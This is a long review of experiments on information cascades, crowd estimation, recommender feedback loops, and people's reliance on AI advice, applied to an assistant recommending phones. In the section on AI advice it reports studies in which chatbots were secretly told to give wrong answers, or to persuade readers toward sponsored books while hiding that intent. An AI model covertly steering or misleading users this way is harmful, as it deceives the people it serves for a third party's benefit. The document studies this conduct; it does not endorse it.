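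When people broke a cascade, 84% of the time they had drawn a ball that contradicted it. The people after them could therefore learn something from that choice, whereas in the standard model choices made during a cascade carry no information. In a model by Goeree and colleagues, people make more mistakes when the consequences are smaller, and everyone knows this. Cascades in that model are temporary, and the group's beliefs eventually converge on the truth.

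The group converged slowly in the experiment. When a wrong cascade broke, a correct one replaced it only about 21% of the time, and otherwise the wrong one formed again. But fewer than 6% of the correct cascades that broke were replaced by a wrong one, so the group tended to improve over time.

### How far people trust their own signal

Cascades break because people hold on to their own information longer than they should in theory. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and used participants' actual choices to estimate when copying would have been the better choice. A rational person should abandon their own signal once it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When copying others was the better choice, most participants did not do it.

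If people need odds of about 2 to 1 before they give up their own signal, that could explain why cascades last longer in some experiments than in others. When a cascade starts with a lead of two, the odds against a contrary signal equal the strength of one signal. These odds are 1.25 to 1 if signals are right five times in nine, 2 to 1 if they are right two times in three, and 3 to 1 if they are right three times in four. Goeree and colleagues tested all three accuracies. Cascades lasted to the end in 5 of 172 queues at the lowest accuracy, 20 of 150 at the middle one, and 28 of 30 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single session with 20 people per queue, but the pattern fits a threshold of about 2 to 1. The theory may therefore describe well-informed people better than poorly informed ones.

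The size of this bias is in dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a flaw in how Weizsäcker estimated the odds, which they described in a comment with the same title as his paper, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* He had counted how often each signal turned out to be right in the data, although participants already knew its true accuracy. In a small experiment, an unlucky run of draws can make copying look better than it was. When they applied his method to simulated players who responded sensibly to the true odds, those players looked biased too.

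Ziegelmeyer and colleagues recalculated the results with the true accuracies, using 30,683 decisions from a slightly different set of experiments, and found a smaller bias. Participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's estimate of 44%, and abandoned their own signal once the odds against it reached about 1.6 to 1. When following their own signal was better, they did so 92% of the time. Their losses were modest. They earned 87% of what they could have earned where copying was better and 93% where following their own signal was. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite one experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in which the bias nearly disappeared.

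The evidence still indicates that people in most of these experiments give somewhat too much weight to their private signals. This makes their own choices less accurate, because a person who breaks a cascade to follow a contrary signal is usually wrong. But it helps the people who choose after them, who get information they would otherwise have missed.

### When well-informed people give in

People don't always lean towards their own information, and the exceptions affect whether newcomers can correct a group's mistake. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, had seven participants guess in public, one after another, with signals that were right two times in three. Others watched these guesses and made their own in private, some with weak signals (right 57% of the time), some with medium signals (67%) and some with strong ones (86%).

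Watchers with strong signals should always have followed them, because the public guesses never contained more information than about two medium signals. That gave the crowd's view odds of 4 to 1, against 6 to 1 for the watcher's own signal. Yet when the public guesses against them outnumbered those in their favour by four or more, the average watcher with a strong signal went along with the majority. They would have earned more if they had never seen the guesses. Watchers with weak signals, by contrast, gave their own information too much weight.

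People may trust long runs too much because they count each guess as separate evidence. Four independent signals would give odds of 16 to 1, enough to outweigh even a strong signal. But March and Ziegelmeyer found that people with strong signals also gave in too easily when they saw the others' signals directly, so double-counting can't be the whole explanation. About a third of the watchers learned well from others, a third herded too much, and a third relied too much on their own signals.

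This result weakens the idea that better-informed newcomers will break a wrong cascade. In theory, they have good reason to do so at any point, but in this experiment they were least likely to once many others had agreed. An expert buyer may go against two earlier purchases of phone A but not ten.

### Does seeing other people's choices help?

In most of these experiments each person chose once. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 participants guessed repeatedly over 20 rounds, mostly in groups of eight. The task was again to work out which of two urns the balls came from. Everyone got a fresh draw each round, which pointed to the correct urn only 60% of the time. The groups differed in whether members could see each other's draws, each other's past guesses, both, or neither.

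People who saw others' guesses did significantly better than people who saw only their own draws. Seeing the guesses helped even when everyone could already see all the draws, although the guesses then added no information about the urn and a rational person would have ignored them. Participants copied mainly when the draws were almost evenly split, which is when it is hardest to tell which colour is ahead. They probably used the other members' guesses to check their own counting.

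The comparison is slightly uneven, because everyone who saw only the draws took part online, while about half of those who saw both took part in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found similar results online and in the laboratory wherever they could compare the two. An earlier experiment with groups of two found no benefit from seeing the other person's choices, so the advantage may depend on having several people to learn from.

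Imitation can also do harm. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment in which four people chose at the same time in each period, after seeing earlier choices. Because those earlier choices repeated the same information, rational participants would sometimes have gone against them. The actual participants rarely did, and on average they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

Groups of eight did better than groups of four when members could see the evidence each had drawn as well as each other's guesses, but not when they could see only the guesses.

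## What changes when people see what others chose

The cascade experiments used small groups and questions with a right answer, whereas bestseller lists and star ratings reach thousands of people at once and often cover matters of taste, such as songs. Researchers can study the effect of these figures by comparing people who see them with people who don't. Ideally, they also run the same market several times, because a hit might have failed with different first listeners.

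### Eight versions of one music chart

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited 14,341 visitors, mostly from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to play, rated them, and could then download them. A randomly assigned group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each world started with no downloads.

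Salganik and colleagues used the choices of visitors who saw no download counts to measure each song's quality, meaning how much it appeals to people like these when nobody influences them. They then measured how unequally downloads were spread over the songs, and how much each song's share of downloads differed between worlds.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors who saw the download counts also saw the songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, downloads were spread more unequally in all eight worlds than in the market without counts, and a song's success was harder to predict. Both effects were larger in the second version. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible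 for the others.

The second version made the counts more noticeable and also put popular songs where people look first, so its larger effects may come partly from position. Similarly, when an AI assistant names phone A first, phone A gains even if the reader doesn't take the order as advice. Visitors listened to a song before deciding whether to download it, so the counts may have worked mainly by influencing which songs they tried.

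In each world, the chart would have looked like a fair summary of what listeners liked. Comparing the worlds is the only way to tell how much of it was accidental, and that is impossible in real markets. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this element of chance is why experts are so bad at predicting hits. The researchers also expect social influence to be stronger outside the experiment, where advertising and reviews add to it.

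### A random first vote

A comment on a news site may have many positive votes because it is good or because early votes attracted later ones. To separate the two explanations, Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral gave randomly chosen comments an artificial up or down vote. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a site similar to Reddit.

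The Living Library's *Social influence bias*, which reprints the results from the paper's abstract, reports that positive influence made positive ratings 32% more likely. This effect accumulated until final ratings were 25% higher on average, but readers tended to correct artificial negative votes. The strength of the herding also depended on the topic and on whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, because a rating depends partly on the ratings that came before it.

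If this pattern holds elsewhere, undeserved praise lasts longer than undeserved criticism. An assistant's recommendation is closer to praise than to criticism. When an assistant leaves a good phone out of its answer, users see no unfair criticism to correct.

### Estimates that converge

Songs and comments have no true score. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) instead used factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They put 144 students into groups of 12, asked each student to answer six questions five times, and paid them for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates.

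When students saw others' answers, the estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective error barely changed. Students also became more confident.

It may seem odd that estimates can converge without the group becoming more or less accurate. For any set of estimates, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of the estimates. Suppose five people guess how many months phone A will last, and the true figure is 30:

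| | Guesses (months) | Average | Squared error of the average | Variance | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 25, 30, 45, 50 | 34 | 16 | 134 | 150 |
| After everyone moves halfway to 34 | 27, 29.5, 32, 39.5, 42 | 34 | 16 | 33.5 | 49.5 |

After seeing the average, the individuals are much more accurate overall, even though the person who had guessed 30 is now wrong. The group's average is exactly as wrong as before. The same arithmetic applies to the students. If the group's error stayed the same and the variance shrank, their individual errors must have fallen overall.

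The word "undermine" in the title refers to the effect on anyone who relies on the group. An outsider who sees guesses between 27 and 42 has more reason to feel certain than one who sees guesses between 20 and 50, though the average is no better. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the middle estimates an observer needs before the range of those estimates includes the truth. With social influence, the observer needed about one more estimate on each side of the middle.

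*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the lack of improvement as surprising, because earlier work had found that feedback about other people's estimates made groups more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues did see a slight improvement, especially when students saw the average. They explain that most students guessed too low but a few guessed enormous numbers, so the average pulled typical guesses up towards the truth. For the murder question, the true figure was 198, the median guess was 170, and the first guesses averaged 838. To keep the few huge guesses from dominating, Lorenz and colleagues judged each group by its geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates.

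### Equal influence and a dominant member

A later experiment by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found clearer gains. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in full. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar, and let everyone revise their first answer twice. Some people worked in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of connections, and others in networks of 40 where one member, picked at random, was highly connected. Between rounds, people in both kinds of network saw the average estimate of those they were connected to. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

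In the 13 networks with equal connections, the spread of the estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10%, and the error of its median fell by 12%. People in the control group improved by only 3%, and their collective accuracy didn't change significantly.

The mean improved because accurate people changed their answers less. In Becker's model, each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. If everyone gives their own estimate the same weight and has the same number of connections, the group's mean does not change, as in the table. But if the three people who guessed 20, 25 and 30 move only a quarter of the way towards 34, while the two who guessed 45 and 50 move three quarters of the way, the mean falls from 34 to 31.3. The most accurate people gain influence, although nobody knows who they are.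 Consistent with this explanation, the group's mean improved more in the experiment when accuracy was more strongly associated with holding firm (a correlation of 0.71).

Lorenz and colleagues also gave everyone an equal position, because each student saw the average or the estimates of the whole group. A dominant member therefore can't explain why they found so little improvement. Becker argues that their groups were too few and too small to detect an improvement, and supports this with simulations based on their data. The two experiments also used different questions and measures of group accuracy. In both, seeing others' estimates reduced the spread and made individuals more accurate, but the results differ on whether the group became slightly more accurate or didn't improve at all.

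Becker's other networks show what a dominant member does. The estimates converged just as much, with the spread falling by 42%, but on average the group became neither more nor less accurate. The result depended on the first estimate of the person at the centre:

| Network | Change in error of the group's mean | Change in error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Equal connections | −10% | −12% |
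| Central member, whose estimate pulled towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Central member, whose estimate pulled away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

The gap between the central person's first estimate and the group's mean strongly predicted how the group later moved, with a correlation of 0.92. Accurate people still held to their estimates, but this no longer measurably affected the group.

A central person could improve the group's estimate without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who estimates 120 is further off than the group but pulls its mean in the right direction.

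### When a central voice helps

*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls a network's centralisation the key property governing the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) argues that the network alone isn't enough to predict the result, which also depends on how people's first guesses are distributed.

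They describe a group's final estimate with a simple formula:

final estimate = ω × (one person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average of everyone's estimates)

Here ω is the extra influence of the central person, from 0 (everyone counts equally) to 1 (only that person counts). Suppose five people guess that the number of murders was 100, 150, 200, 250 and 20,000, when the true number is 198. The average guess is 4,140. If one of the five, picked at random, has an ω of one third, the group ends up closer to 198 four times out of five, because the extra weight on that person's guess reduces the weight on 20,000. When guesses are spread symmetrically around the truth, there is no absurd guess to offset, and giving one person extra influence mostly adds that person's error.

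Almaatouq and colleagues tested this idea on data from four earlier experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 people. More centralised influence was associated with smaller errors when a few very high guesses stretched the distribution, and with larger errors when the guesses followed a bell curve. They placed all four experiments on one scale by assuming that any social interaction makes influence more unequal, since some people are more persuasive or more stubborn.

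The answer also depends on how one counts errors. In the murder example, the fifth case produces a very large error, because the person who guessed 20,000 is at the centre and the group's estimate rises to about 9,400. Their theoretical result concerns how often the centralised group comes closer to the truth. If people's first guesses are independent and come from the same distribution, putting a randomly chosen person at the centre always increases the average squared error, because it adds variance without changing the expected estimate. A centralised group can therefore be closer to the truth more often and still have a larger average squared error.

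The formula also implies that, for independent guesses with no shared bias, a central weight of ω has the same effect on the group's variance as an error correlation of ω² between every pair of members. So by the averaging formula from the first section, even a very large crowd is worth at most 1/ω² independent judges. That is 25 judges if the central voice has a fifth of the influence, nine if it has a third, and four if it has half.

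An AI assistant is more like the centre of such a network than like a neighbour or a download count. Becker's centralised networks had about enough connections to link one person to the other 39, so most members heard from the centre and few others. The thousand phone buyers all receive the assistant's answer and don't see what the others decided. Because they don't learn one another's private signals, buyers with accurate signals can't gain influence by holding firm, as accurate members did in the networks with equal connections.

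The comparison has limits. Becker picked the central person at random, so that person was no better than anyone else on average, whereas companies build assistants to be accurate. The participants also didn't know that one person was at the centre. People who know they are consulting an assistant may trust it more than an anonymous average, or less. Finally, the central person could revise their estimate after seeing the others' estimates, while an assistant usually answers without learning what its other current users think.

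### When past choices produce the next suggestion

Recommender systems use records of what people watched or bought to decide what to show next, and what they show affects the records they learn from later.

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations to show that a recommender system can make each person's choices more varied while making the whole market less varied. Suppose four people each listen to a different band, and a recommender suggests band A to the three who don't know it. Those three now listen to two bands each instead of one, which feels like discovery to them, but band A's share of the listening has risen from one in four to four in seven. According to Fleder and Hosanagar, the outcome depends on basic choices in the system's design.

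In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the feedback between a recommender and communities of 100 users. Each user chose items based on personal taste and the item's place in the list, with tenth place counting about a sixth as much as first. When the recommender learned from users' choices only once, users temporarily became slightly more alike. When it kept retraining on choices it had already influenced, they became more alike than their tastes justified and gained nothing from it. This happened with every method except random recommendations. Across the whole community, the effect was strongest when the system recommended what was popular. Users who got less value from their choices had generally become more like their nearest neighbours.

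Chaney and colleagues assumed that simulated users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before they chose. Real people facing thousands of films know much less. A recommender can teach the simulated users very little, so this assumption may account for much of the lack of benefit.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) supports the pattern that Fleder and Hosanagar described. All but one of the simulated recommenders increased individual exploration while reducing collective diversity. With one system, the average similarity between users rose by up to 110% as they came to rely on it fully. The exception was the most accurate system, and when users relied on it completely, collective diversity returned to roughly its starting level.

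Field evidence from Netflix points the other way. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improved version recommended the most popular 5% of titles less often and moderately popular ones more often. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, fell 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing. Viewing hours rose 0.37%, and the number of different titles watched rose 1.2%. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

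Aridor and colleagues attribute this to recommenders' tendency to fall back on popular titles. A recommender with too little information about who would enjoy an obscure film does best to suggest a hit. As it gets better at inferring tastes from limited data, it needs to do this less often, which also helps explain why older, cruder systems might have concentrated demand. Aridor and colleagues also mention a Spotify experiment in which personalised recommendations spread listening more widely than unpersonalised ones.

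The Netflix result is strong evidence on a narrower question than the simulations address. It compares a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so it doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender. Sixty days is also short for a feedback loop that may take years to build up. All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, but the experiment was large and randomized, so its basic findings are hard to dismiss. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the wider evidence on diversity as conflicting.

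Personalisation accounts for much of the difference between Netflix and the music market. Everyone in the same world of the music market saw the same download counts, but Netflix arranges each subscriber's home page separately, so even strong influence can push people in different directions. An assistant that a stranger asks about phones under $400 often knows little about their tastes. The Netflix study's reasoning suggests that it will fall back on popular phones more often than Netflix falls back on hits.

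Showing people an option has a large effect on whether they choose it, separate from how well it suits them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates, from a model of Netflix viewing, that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. It also estimates that replacing the current system with random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase the diversity of what people watch. A film costs a subscriber nothing extra and is easy to abandon, so an assistant's recommendation of a phone could have a much smaller effect.

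## How far people follow an AI assistant's suggestion

Experiments on AI advice have produced seemingly contradictory results. In one, people who consulted a chatbot accepted four out of five of its wrong answers. In another, radiologists gained nothing on average from a tool that was more accurate than most of them. The experiments differed in their participants, their tasks and the form of the advice. They also used different measures, as some researchers report how often people follow a suggestion and others report the suggestion's effect.

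### Accepting wrong answers

The simplest test is to give people wrong advice about something they can already do. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, ran four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers, people who do small paid tasks online, sorted images into categories. The design borrows from classic conformity experiments, in which a person hears others give an obviously wrong answer before answering. The workers could do the task perfectly without help, but a substantial share followed wrong labels that supposedly came from an AI.

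*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier version with 1,085 people, found that workers followed the AI's suggestion in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, and more often than they followed identical advice from humans. These workers made almost no errors on their own, so the follow rate is nearly the same as the effect of the suggestion.

Workers followed the AI's suggestions partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with it. This discomfort is a different explanation from ease and endorsement, which seemed to fit assistants best in the research on defaults. Someone who feels it may know the right answer and still not give it.

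Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that people followed AI suggestions much more often. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*, and distinguish it from deliberately handing a tool one part of a task, such as a calculation. Their participants answered seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

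In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive but wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

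The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When the chatbot was wrong, people asked it for help on 52.8% of the puzzles. If it had no effect on the rest, the overall drop of 14.3 points means that wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people asked for help. By the same reasoning, right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points when people asked for them.

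The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who could use it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

These participants had reason to trust the chatbot. Chatbots usually get such puzzles right, which is why Shaw and Nave had to instruct theirs to give wrong answers. Those answers also matched the wrong guess people tend to make first, so the advice seemed to confirm what they already thought. Far fewer workers followed wrong advice on Liel and Zalmanson's images, where they could see the right answer.

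Advice can also lead people to answer when they otherwise wouldn't have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. In a group, someone who would have abstained then adds a vote for the assistant's answer without adding any information.

### Teachers and radiologists

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals catch an AI's mistakes. They had 1,339 Greek teachers review student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10 and showed which of the five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was right and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. About half of the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague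 had given the mark, and the others read that an AI system had.

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had set it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers and between regions, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, to the distance from the fair mark. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

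The harsh mark was 3 points too low, so labeling it as AI advice left about another tenth of the error uncorrected. Teachers in both groups corrected roughly half of the error. No group graded the work without a suggested mark, so the experiment measures the effect of attributing advice to an AI rather than the effect of the advice itself.

Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the AI grader as less able than a human colleague in both versions of the experiment, and they gave these ratings after they had given their own mark.

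In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The researchers compared the readings with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a perfect combination of the AI's information with the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

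Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but it didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve accuracy. Access to the AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, but reduced accuracy when its estimate was in the middle of the range. It also reduced the accuracy of radiologists who had been confident, before seeing the AI's estimate, that the patient was healthy.

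Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence, which in simplified form is:

log odds after seeing the AI's estimate = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The radiologists' d was close to 1, but their b was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

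An invented case shows how these errors interact. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist examines a faint shadow, judges it probably harmless, and lowers the odds of disease to 1 to 9, or 10%. Mainly because of the same shadow, the AI estimates 50%, or even odds, which is 4 times the original odds. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence multiplies 1 to 9 by 4 and arrives at 31%. One who also gives it only half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies by 2, the square root of 4, and arrives at 18%. If the AI based its estimate only on the shadow, the right answer is still 10%.

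In this case, underweighting the AI's advice limits the damage from counting the shadow twice. Double counting can make the advice harmful, but Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone never does, because a person who gives the advice too little weight still gains something from it.

In Krass's (2025) interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring compares the radiologists with fact-checkers who also saw an AI's probability estimates. The fact-checkers sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% probability of being true. Moehring attributes this mainly to overconfidence in their own judgment, whereas the radiologists assessed their own information about correctly but neglected the AI's. Both groups resemble the participants in cascade experiments, who hold on to their private signals longer than they should.

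People may also reject AI advice because of how they think following it makes them look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) found in an online experiment that this concern led participants to disregard the advice and perform worse, even when other people's opinions of them did not affect their pay. Almog's participants seem to have worried about being seen to depend on the AI, whereas Liel and Zalmanson's workers felt uncomfortable contradicting it, so social pressure can work in either direction. Someone at home asking a chatbot about phones has no audience, which should remove the concern that made Almog's participants resist.

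### Recommendations to shoppers

*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it sounds, because an assistant often suggests several products when the user wants only one. If it lists five phones and every user buys one of them, 80% of its suggestions are still rejected.

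Shoppers say they are cautious about AI suggestions. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers and found that at most 11% would let AI make a purchase decision for them, even for cheap goods such as household supplies. RetailWire's *Will Shoppers Ever Stop Second-Guessing AI Brand Recommendations?* (2026) describes a survey in which 98% of consumers checked other sources after an AI recommended a brand they didn't know. But in a survey of Americans who shop with AI, reported in EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility*, half said they had at least sometimes left their usual brand because of an AI recommendation.

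These answers are compatible, since people can refuse to delegate a purchase, check a few reviews, and still buy the phone the assistant named. The answers are also all self-reported, and people may not know what they would have bought without the advice.

In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied behavior instead. They work at Scrunch AI, a marketing-analytics firm with a panel of people who let it record their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For each brand an assistant recommended, they compared what the user did in the following week with what the same user did in three earlier weeks.

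Iannelli and Ai's main difficulty was that assistants often mention brands people already use. Someone who asks how to find a Netflix download, for example, will probably visit Netflix anyway. They therefore focused on users who had shown no recent interest in the brand. After a recommendation, the share of these users who searched for the brand on Google rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Visits to the brand's own website rose by 2.4 percentage points, and visits to its products on retailers' sites rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

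A passing mention was followed by smaller increases, of 1.8 points in searches and 0.3 in retailer visits. Competing brands that the same answer didn't name gained only 0.6 points in searches, so a general interest in buying a product such as a running watch can't explain most of the increase. But the study is observational, and the same pattern would appear if users already had one brand in mind when they asked. Iannelli and Ai didn't observe purchases, and they withhold the size of the panel for commercial reasons.

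*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each chose one book from a real catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and about 20% of readers would have picked one without any influence.

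In one experiment, 22.4% of readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books ranked near the top chose a sponsored book. The share was 26.8% among readers whose chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% among those whose chatbot was instructed to persuade them to choose one. The results were similar for all five AI models tested, which included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

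A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the share only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share fell to 40.7%, but the chatbot's influence was also harder to notice. About 15% of the people who talked to this version reported any bias, compared with 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive one.

Readers who had taken the chatbot's advice didn't seem to regret it. After choosing, everyone could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept the book whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups. Little was at stake in this experiment, since most people preferred a dollar to the book, and the chatbot worked for a seller. An assistant trying to help might be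 less pushy, but readers might also have more reason to follow it.

Several of these studies allow a comparison between the follow rate and the effect of the suggestion:

| Suggestion | Chose it after the suggestion | Would have chosen it anyway | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on an easy image (Liel and Zalmanson) | 8.8–26.5% | almost nobody | about 9–27 |
| Right answer to a puzzle, when people asked (Shaw and Nave) | 92.7% | about 46% | about 46 |
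| Wrong answer to a puzzle, when people asked (Shaw and Nave) | 79.8% | at most about 53% | at least about 27 |
| Sponsored books listed first (Salvi and colleagues) | 26.8% | 20% | 7 |
| Sponsored books actively promoted (Salvi and colleagues) | 61.2% | 20% | 41 |
| Search for a recommended brand (Iannelli and Ai) | 7.2% | 2.9% | 4.3 |
| Retailer visit for a recommended brand (Iannelli and Ai) | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.0 |

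Iannelli and Ai's figures are much smaller than the others, but they come from everyday conversations, after which many users weren't about to buy anything. Readers in the book experiment, by contrast, had to choose a book on the spot. In Iannelli and Ai's data, a recommendation still more than doubled both searches and retailer visits.

### What moves the follow rate

People seem to follow advice less when they think a mistake would matter. Workers in Liel and Zalmanson's study conformed less when they believed their decisions had a large real-world impact. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* reports that 36.7% of consumers are comfortable buying household items mainly on an AI's recommendation, but only 5.8% are comfortable doing so for baby products.

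Paying people to be accurate has a less clear effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for a group without payment or feedback. But payment and feedback also made them better at solving puzzles alone:

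| | Solved without a chatbot | Solved when the chatbot was wrong | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 |

Participants who received payment and feedback were more accurate with or without the chatbot, but access to bad advice reduced their accuracy at least as much as it reduced other participants'. The difference between the two reductions may be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without a chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which may have mattered more because it exposed the chatbot's errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

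High stakes can even encourage people to follow advice, if doing so protects them from blame. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation may face more criticism if the defendant commits another crime. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In close cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40%. If judges follow recommendations against their own view of a defendant, their decisions no longer reflect what they know.

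Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from an AI's influence. Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, however. A later analysis of the radiologist data found that neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without the AI predicted who would benefit from it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to accept wrong answers, but in the second, the score didn't predict whether people followed the AI. Trust in AI predicted this in both experiments, which fits research showing that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them.

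The wording of a suggestion matters more than its place in a list. In the book experiment, putting sponsored books first in a neutral chat added about 7 points, while arguing for them added about 41. Iannelli and Ai found that a recommendation moved people two to three times as much as a passing mention. The order in which an assistant named brands made no reliable difference. If these results hold generally, calling phone A the best choice should matter more than naming it first.

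It is harder to tell whether a confident tone makes people more likely to follow a suggestion. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always presented its wrong answers confidently, so we can't tell from their results how people would have responded to a hesitant version. The radiologists saw the AI's confidence as a number, and their judgment got worse when that number was middling. An assistant that expressed doubt could also harm the judgment of people who had already considered the reason for it.

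Time pressure didn't make people follow advice more, even though following it saves effort. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot, they accepted 72.3% of its wrong answers, about the same as the 74.6% among people with unlimited time. They opened the chat slightly less often, perhaps because typing a question also takes time. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less. The radiologists took about 4% longer per case when they had the AI, so they didn't use it to save time.

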